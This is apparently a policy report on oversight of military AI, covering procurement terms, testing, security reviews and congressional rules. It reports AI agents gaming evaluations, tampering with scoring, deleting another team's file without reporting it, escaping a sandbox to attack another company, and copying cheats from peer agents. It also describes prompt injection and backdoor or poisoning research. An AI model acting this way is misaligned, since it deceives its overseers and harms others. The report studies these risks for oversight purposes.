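Anthropic argues that the law on surveillance has fallen behind. Much of the old protection existed because surveillance took so much labour. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst needs two hours to profile one person from lawfully obtained records, such as location data that a company has bought and resold. Profiling a million people would take two million hours, or about 1,000 working years, so no agency would attempt it. An LLM that did each profile in a minute would need about 16,700 hours, and 100 copies in parallel could finish in a week. The practice could therefore become feasible without any change in what the law permits. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

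Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, since the Pentagon's main policy on them is an internal directive that it can rewrite without Congress. A contract clause that permits any lawful use therefore gives the department considerable power over the limits on its own use of a model.

But a supplier's terms are a poor substitute for better laws. They cover only one company's model, the company usually can't see whether the customer obeys them, and the customer can switch to a supplier without them, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Even if Anthropic was right about the gaps in the law, its bans could protect people for long only if other leading suppliers imposed similar ones.

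It therefore matters whether exclusion deters other companies from setting limits. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million, or $100 million a year on average. But the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. A company willing to risk one contract over a principle might hesitate to risk that much.

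Anthropic made the estimate for its lawsuit, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen. But there is some evidence of real effects. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

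None of this proves that another AI company dropped a limit out of fear. A company is unlikely to announce such a decision, so it would be hard to detect from outside. OpenAI's terms are consistent with deterrence, but Altman may believe that military decisions belong to the government. Researchers could compare suppliers' published usage policies from before and after February 2026. Deterrence would be a more likely explanation if several firms weakened their military limits soon after that date and could not point to better reliability or new laws.

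### Microsoft and Nimbus in Israel

Microsoft had a means of enforcing its terms that Anthropic lacked, because it hosted its customer's data. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

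Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The company could therefore find enough evidence to act while protecting the customer's privacy, but it acted only after journalists had described what was happening. The withdrawal also had limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the August story, so Israel probably kept the recordings. Microsoft continued other work in the country, including cybersecurity.

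Israel had reportedly protected itself against this kind of withdrawal in a different contract. Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they think its use breaks their ordinary terms of service. The contract reportedly lets Israel use the services for anything Israeli law permits. The outlets also reported that the companies would use a secret signal to warn Israel if a foreign court made them hand over its data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

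An any-lawful-use clause lets the customer use a product for every legal purpose but may still let the supplier leave. The reported Nimbus terms go further and ban withdrawal. This protects a government from losing its computing in the middle of a war, but a supplier that discovers a serious abuse has to keep providing the service or break the contract. A notice period would be a compromise, under which the supplier could immediately stop selling new services but would have to keep existing ones running for, say, six months, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. That would protect current operations, but people harmed by the abuse would have to wait six months for the supplier's decision to take full effect.

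## Testing and securing systems before and during use

Contract terms set out how a force may use a model, but they don't show whether the model works or whether anyone has tampered with it. A buyer can get evidence on those questions from the supplier's own evaluation, a government assessment, security accreditation, operational testing with real users, and monitoring after each update. These checks cover different things, so passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

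### What each check can find

Suppose a force wants to add a new LLM to MSS to summarise reports about missile launchers. The supplier tests the model first, and may find faults that outsiders would miss because it knows what the model was trained on and can ask it millions of questions. But the supplier normally can't test the model on the force's classified reports, and it wants to make the sale. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), most data on model safety still comes from the developers.

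Government assessors have no stake in the sale and can give several suppliers' models the same questions, including classified ones. But they usually test the models by themselves, so they would not detect a problem in the surrounding system, such as MSS cutting off long reports after ten pages before passing them to the model.

Security accreditation examines the system around the model, including who can log in, what each person can see and whether the software has known flaws. Because accreditation mainly covers access and tampering, a summariser could pass and still misreport launchers in every summary.

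In an operational test, soldiers use the whole system for realistic tasks. This could reveal that officers stop opening the original reports once they have summaries, which testing the model alone would not show. Such tests are slow and expensive. They also last only days or weeks, so they may miss rare errors, and the people playing the enemy may not think of everything a real enemy would try.

Monitoring covers real operations, but it works best for faults that users can see. An analyst will report a garbled summary but may never learn that a clear one left out a launcher.

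### Why a pass may not last

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it worse at something important. Suppose testers give a vision model 900 pictures of launchers in the desert and 100 in snow. The old version misses 5 percent of each group, or 50 in total. The new version misses 3 percent in the desert and 15 percent in snow, or 42 in total. It misses fewer overall, but a unit using it in the Arctic would miss three times as many launchers as before.

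Capabilities can also change abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and tested whether three OpenAI models could find one on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An agency that had judged the older model unable to attack a well-defended network would have to assess its successors separately. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do but not how the public versions would respond, so a buyer needs tests of the version and settings it will use.

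Connecting AI agents can change their behaviour even if nobody updates them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record listed that cheat as accepted, 94 percent cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was listed as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

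A force that runs many agents on one platform should test them together. If the force catches one agent cheating, it should also remove the cheating method from any records that other agents read.

Repeating every check after every update would be impractical. The AI security company Gray Swan lists reports on five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and planning an operational test can take longer than that. A more practical routine is to run each new version on a fixed set of past cases, compare the results by terrain and weather, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse. The force could then save tests with soldiers for updates that change what the soldiers see or do. Testers would have to keep the cases secret and replace some regularly, or suppliers might train their models to pass.

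### The Army's warning about NGC2

A security review can find serious faults in a system that works well for its users. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

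On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo telling the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get in and stay there undetected. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports the memo's findings that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did.

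Overly broad access and missing logs make each other worse. A disloyal user, or someone who stole a user's password, could read secret plans unrelated to that user's job, and investigators would have no record of it. Missing logs would also make a mistaken strike hard to investigate, since nobody could establish which images a reviewer had opened.

NGC2 also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 possible flaws still to be reviewed, some of which may have been harmless. Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

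When the memo became public that autumn, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the memo's main criticisms, which concerned the combined system and the applications running on it.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army rank and reduce the flaws. He said most took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

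The review was timely because the Army found these problems before its planned expansion of NGC2 to a whole division, as dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes. But the evidence that the problems are fixed comes from fairly general statements by the Army and its suppliers. Outsiders can't use these statements to confirm that NGC2 now limits and logs each user's access.

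There is better evidence that the Army changed how it approves software for operational use. Joe Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernisation, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it is used in operations. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that security teams keep scanning software while it is in use.

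Tests with soldiers were much more favourable than the memo. In one live-fire exercise, crews using the new software fired 26 howitzer missions, and Anduril reported that they fired in seconds while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in a later exercise the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, although some software was not ready. These results are compatible with Chiulli's warning, because a fast firing order doesn't show a gun crew who else is reading the data.

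Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead NGC2's shared data layer. The following month soldiers tested more than 90 technologies in another exercise. According to DefenseScoop (2026), they found live location tracking and some AI applications useful. Officials said some systems would not go forward but did not name them. This suggests that testing affected the Army's choices, but other buyers can't learn from the failures without knowing which products were involved.

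### Staff cuts at the test office

The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The armed services conduct the operational tests, and DOT&E oversees them and makes its own assessment of the results.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, Military Times (2025) reported. He said that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Accounts of its earlier size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them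 filled. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cuts, and also shows a partial recovery by January 2026:

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
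| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber assessment programme, which matters most for software security, had regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare had regained only one of the 15 it lost.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the Pentagon cancelled or merged some of them. On GAO's figures, the office had about 3.0 programmes per civilian post before the cuts, 5.8 just after them, and 3.8 by January 2026, assuming the list stayed the same length. This is a rough measure of workload, since not every post involves assessing programmes.

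The staff who assess programmes told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They had an interest in stressing the harm because their office had shrunk. But some effects don't depend on their opinion, such as the loss of access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a support contract.

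Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for a truck, which the armed services know how to test. A second opinion probably matters more for AI software, because the supplier often knows much more than the buyer and an update can make last year's results obsolete. A smaller test office also makes it harder to test MSS as rigorously as Feinberg expected once it became a program of record.

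DOT&E had little reach over some newer programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier, the faster route for prototyping and fielding equipment. These figures come from a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), in which Warren and a House Democrat urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. GAO reports that DOT&E staff feared the services might choose the middle tier to avoid certain tests, but it doesn't say that this has happened.

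Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its staffing and workload. By the end of July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, which is separate from its duty to report to Congress. The Project on Government Oversight says it has since archived the reports (POGO, 2026), so researchers can still read them.

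### The model assessment framework

The same defence act directs the Pentagon to set common standards for assessing AI models. Section 1533 required a team for this by June 2026 and requires a department-wide framework by June 2027, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

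A common framework could save a lot of repeated work. If one office has measured how often a model invents facts in a summary, another could use that result and spend its time testing the model with its own data and users. But offices may treat approval of a model as approval of every system that contains it. The framework could prevent this by requiring each approval to name the version, settings and uses that testers examined.

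The deadline also comes too late for some purchases. The Pentagon finished replacing Claude about eight months before the framework is due, so it chose the new models before it was required to have common standards for judging them. It tested some of the candidates, but companies and outside researchers can't compare those tests with a published standard.

Other parts of the act fill some of the gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems and testing standards for public models that intelligence agencies use in classified environments. The act also sets deadlines for officials who review the security of cloud software. These should reduce delays, but they may also pressure an official reviewing an application with 200 possible flaws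 to approve it too soon.

### How often models cheat

A test score is less informative if the model got it by cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The US standards agency NIST also found cheating in benchmark records and says its detection tool may have missed some cases.

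Cheating could also cause harm in daily use. If an officer asks an agent to clear a backlog of unverified targets, the agent could mark them all as verified without checking them, and the dashboard would no longer show a backlog.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. The company ran each model as an agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each scenario variant five times. It measured the share of runs in which the agent tampered with the scoring, met the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

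Faisal gives these results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models may be partly due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be explained that way. Models from the same company also differ greatly, so a buyer can't judge a model by its brand. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as the Gemini 4 model that cheated most.

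Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret so that companies can't train on them, but this secrecy makes its work harder for outsiders to check.

Google, OpenAI and xAI supply the Pentagon, but military versions of their models may have different training, instructions and safeguards. The Pentagon also gives its agents different tools and tasks. These percentages therefore don't measure how often agents cheat in MSS, but they are a good reason to run a similar test there.

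A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a report. Gray Swan also tests for this. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while nearly all the attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded. An intelligence agency might care more about this vulnerability than about cheating, because it collects documents from people who want to deceive it.

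In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheating in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company's systems.

Testers can also detect cheating by planting loopholes in tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with computing tasks so that software could automatically detect when an agent used a loophole. This avoids relying on human or AI judges, who can be unreliable. A force could do the same with its own tasks, although an agent might still find a loophole that nobody had planted.

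### Poisoned data and hidden loyalties

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how it behaves. It may make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. A hidden loyalty is a broader kind of secret behaviour, in which someone builds a model to favour one party, such as a company, a politician or a foreign state. For example, a model that compares bids could seem fair in most competitions but favour one contractor in close ones. Unlike the open restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude, a hidden loyalty is unknown to the buyer.

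Researchers have shown parts of this are possible. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a small number of poisoned documents could implant a simple backdoor, and that larger models did not need more poisoned documents than smaller ones. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

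In another, more encouraging experiment published in 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Military buyers may be closer to the fourth team's position, since suppliers rarely share their training data.

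No case of a hidden loyalty in a military model is publicly known. These experiments have not shown that anyone could make a leading model favour one side across many complicated decisions for years without detection. Sabotage by a supplier, an employee or a foreign state is a reasonable fear, but the evidence shows only that some of the methods work in a laboratory.

The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, however, because ordinary testing could easily miss one. Suppose a cue appears in one page out of 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 random pages have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10). They would need about 30,000 pages for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to notice that the model's answer was wrong. MSS users, at up to 6 million pages a day, could encounter it up to about 600 times daily. Testers would be even less likely to find a cue that someone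 had chosen because it would never appear in a test.

A buyer can also reduce the risk by requiring the supplier to record where training data came from and who changed the model, letting government testers examine the model's inner workings, and checking that the installed file is identical to the one they tested. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon's security policy for AI to cover data poisoning. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would count poisoned data and tampering with model updates as security incidents. It would also require realistic testing, activity logs and continued monitoring for AI that supports lethal targeting.

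A force can also give important tasks to two models from different suppliers and have a person investigate when they disagree. This should make it harder for one disloyal supplier to control the result, but it would fail if both models had learned from the same poisoned data. It also takes more computing and staff time, so it makes more sense for drawing up target lists than for routine work such as ordering catering.

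## Oversight by legislatures, auditors and internal rules

Test results can change what a military buys only if they reach someone who has power over the programme and no stake in defending it. In the United States, the people in this position are mainly members of Congress, the staff of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon's inspector general, and senior officials who apply the department's own directives. All of them rely on the Pentagon for most of what they know about its AI.

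### Where outsiders can intervene

Each year, Congress normally passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and creates duties, and a separate defence appropriations act, which provides the money.

| Tool | Information it needs | What secrecy or speed can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising law | Which decisions a system affects | Members may hear of a use only once it is routine |
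| Annual money | What each budget line buys, and from whom | One line may mix several products |
| Reporting duties | A clear event that triggers a report | Details may be classified, and an update may not count as an event |
| GAO audits | Goals, costs and records of results | Without measured goals, auditors have nothing to compare results with |
| Inspector general | Internal documents, logs and witnesses | The defence secretary can stop some audits |
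| Internal directives | An official who recognises that the rule applies | Senior officials can waive or rewrite the rule |

Control over money is Congress's strongest power, but it is hard to use precisely. A member who objected only to the way MSS ranks weapons would find no budget line for that function, because the programme that funds MSS also pays for cloud computing and other companies' apps. Section 1511 of a House draft for fiscal 2027 would let the Pentagon use any of its main types of funds throughout a software product's life. This would help teams that currently need one kind of money to develop code and another to maintain it, but it could make it even harder for members to see how much goes into new functions.

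Congress also often finishes its spending bills late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military operated under a stopgap funding law. Such laws usually hold programmes near the previous year's funding level and block new ones, so they delay software regardless of its quality.

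An annual legislative cycle is slow compared with how quickly AI models can be replaced. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so a committee could hold a hearing on one model and not vote until another was in use.

The inspector general works inside the Pentagon and can investigate without waiting for a budget or a bill. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an audit that would expose operational plans or sensitive intelligence, and targeting software involves both. If the secretary stops an audit on these grounds, the inspector general must tell Congress. The job has also become less secure because President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

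### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

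This doesn't require a person to control each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service that a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then works by itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition.

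An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval:

- Before formal development, the undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
- Before the force uses it in operations, the undersecretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again.

The deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an "urgent military need".

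MSS falls outside the definition because a person orders each strike. The directive therefore requires two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials for a drone that chooses which tank to attack, but none for a platform that helps to shape thousands of strikes. This difference made more sense when software mostly displayed information than it does now that the software proposes targets and weapons to a reviewer who may have only minutes to check them.

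On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There is no public confirmation that he met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version that can be described with confidence. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the public has no right to be told.

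### Duties under the fiscal 2026 act

The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must state what weapon the waiver covers, why it was necessary and how long it should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

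The duty to give notice of a waiver causes little delay because the notice follows the waiver. Its main weakness is that a waiver can outlast its expected duration without a new notice. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon also report extensions and give regular updates on waivers with no end date. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but they argue that these reports might not cover waivers from earlier years.

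Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. By 31 January 2027 the committee must send Congress a report that covers:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI
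- a forecast of how the technology will develop
- its likely effects on military operations
- safeguards to preserve human decisions and prevent misuse
- adversaries' progress and ways to counter it.

The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether it had. Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Busy members could also hand the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disputes. The committee continues until the end of 2027, so Congress could ask in hearings what it has done with its own advice. Senator Jim Banks has already asked for a staff briefing on the committee's plans.

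Section 6602 makes the intelligence agencies' joint chief information officer responsible for identifying widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse. It also covers tracking how well AI performs and documenting its capabilities and limits, according to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which lobbied on the act. Sharing these records could alert an agency to faults that others have already found. The public will probably never see the records, so they will help outside oversight only if the intelligence committees ask for them.

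The act's requirement to assess AI models also leaves out systems with few users. The Pentagon must assess all "major" systems under its new framework by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. MSS easily meets that threshold. The requirement would not cover a tool that 40 planners use to choose targets for cyberattacks, although it could do far more harm than a popular chatbot for writing emails.

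### The unfinished fiscal 2027 act

As of 9 December 2026, no National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 had become law. Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported that the House and Senate had failed to reach a compromise. The chambers released separate versions on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The bills will lapse if the chambers don't agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

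AI is a small part of the dispute. The House passed its earlier version by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats in both chambers objected to the war with Iran. House leaders also planned to attach a voter-identification bill. It is convenient to put AI rules in an annual act that usually passes, but disputes over other issues can delay them. Field (2026) also describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

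The committee drafts from May and June show the main choices, though negotiators may have changed the wording since. The House column below covers the subcommittee responsible for AI and draws on the summaries in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The last column shows Senator Gillibrand's separate proposal, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656).

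| Subject | House draft | Senate committee draft | S. 4656 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Pentagon must update its policy within a year | Detailed rules in law, including supervision and a way to stop the weapon | Ban, with exceptions such as defending bases against missiles |
| Software that recommends strikes | Included in the policy update | Human judgment, testing and records of how targets were selected | Senior approval before use |
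| Nuclear weapons | Not in the summaries | No AI in the decision to launch | No AI in launching or in choosing targets |
| Failures | Programme to report and fix AI incidents | Store of data on failures and near misses | Reports from suppliers, then notice to Congress |
| Purchasing | Framework for deploying new models quickly | Contractors must justify limits on technical data | Contracts must require incident reports |
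| Surveillance of Americans | Not in the summaries | Some protections | Detailed limits |

The House draft addresses operational influence most directly. The updated policy would cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This description fits MSS well, even though a person orders each strike. However, the Pentagon would write most of the rules itself and would have a year to do so, compared with 90 days in the president's memorandum.

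The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft would put the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting an internal document, but it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant waivers. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would allow a new command for robotic systems. The rules rely on DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to check that weapons work under realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

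A purchasing change listed in a Senate Armed Services Committee summary could reduce lock-in. Contractors would have to justify restricting technical data, whereas the burden now falls mainly on the government. The effect on MSS would depend on whether "technical data" included the platform's definitions and the links between its records.

The proposals differ most on surveillance. S. 4656 would stop the Pentagon using AI to identify a person across databases, track routines, assign risk scores or build dossiers on Americans in the United States. It makes exceptions for cyber defence, consent and credible threats to military personnel or bases. It would also forbid using AI on purchased data mainly to get around legal protections, which is roughly the gap in the law that Anthropic described during its dispute with the Pentagon. The Senate committee's protections are less specific.

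The 8 December version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains at least one promising change for auditors and researchers. Section 212 deals partly with the "availability of annual reports" on operational testing and looks like a response to DOT&E's removal of those reports from its website.

#### Notice to Congress under S. 4656

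S. 4656 would classify some uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting. An undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each such use in writing. The defense secretary would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment of a category of these uses. The notice would describe the system, its missions, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could notify the committees up to 48 hours after deployment.

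Under the bill's wording, the Pentagon could argue that the first deployment in the "category" of AI support for lethal targeting has already happened, because it has used AI for that purpose for years. The bill might then require no notice when MSS gets a new LLM or starts using agents to draft strike orders. A better trigger would be a change in what the software does, such as when it starts to recommend targets that people previously had to find.

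The bill sets faster deadlines for incidents. A supplier would have 72 hours to report stolen model files or poisoned data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception. The secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. Congress could therefore learn of poisoned data within ten days and of a deceptive model within 14. This is quick by congressional standards, but MSS could process tens of millions of pages in that time.

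The bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026, remains a proposal. The Senate committee based its own draft largely on a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

### What auditors have found

In April 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments in CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and no measured goals for tracking progress. Officials had announced a first working version more than a year earlier. The armed services were running their own projects, and the department could not show how much closer these had brought it to a connected force.

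A measurable goal would have made such announcements easier to judge. For instance, the Pentagon could aim to pass a target from an Air Force sensor to an Army launcher within two minutes in 95 percent of attempts, even when the enemy is jamming communications. Auditors could compare the results with that goal each year.

Since then the Pentagon has moved MSS to the CDAO, described AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone" of CJADC2 and requested $2.3 billion for MSS and a related platform. These steps partly address GAO's concerns by settling which office is in charge and which product most of the force will use, but they don't supply the missing measures. They may even make that problem harder to fix, since a department that has already spread one platform across the force has less reason to set a goal the platform might miss.

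Audit findings can be slow to lead to change. In an earlier audit, in June 2023, GAO recommended that the Pentagon issue department-wide guidance on buying AI. The fiscal 2026 act now requires guidelines for evaluating models before purchase, as part of work due by June 2027, four years after that recommendation. GAO can't force the Pentagon to act. By law the department must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about a recommendation, but it can disagree or promise future action. A recommendation matters most when a committee adopts it, as Congress did here.

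Staff at the US Government Accountability Office can hold security clearances and see classified records, but the public often gets a shorter version of their reports. Because an audit takes many months, it is better suited to finding persistent faults, such as missing goals or poor records, than to assessing a model that the Pentagon may replace before the report comes out.

### Scrutiny in the United Kingdom

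British ministers sit in Parliament and must answer questions there, so members can challenge the person in charge without passing a law. Select committees of backbench members can take evidence and publish reports, to which the government is expected to reply within two months. The National Audit Office examines spending much as GAO does, and the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee then questions senior officials about its findings.

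In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. It called for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control and for an official definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition, arguing in part that a narrow one could soon be out of date. Without a definition, Parliament finds it harder to establish which weapons its questions cover. In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee instead pressed for faster progress. Its report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* criticised the gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and its progress.

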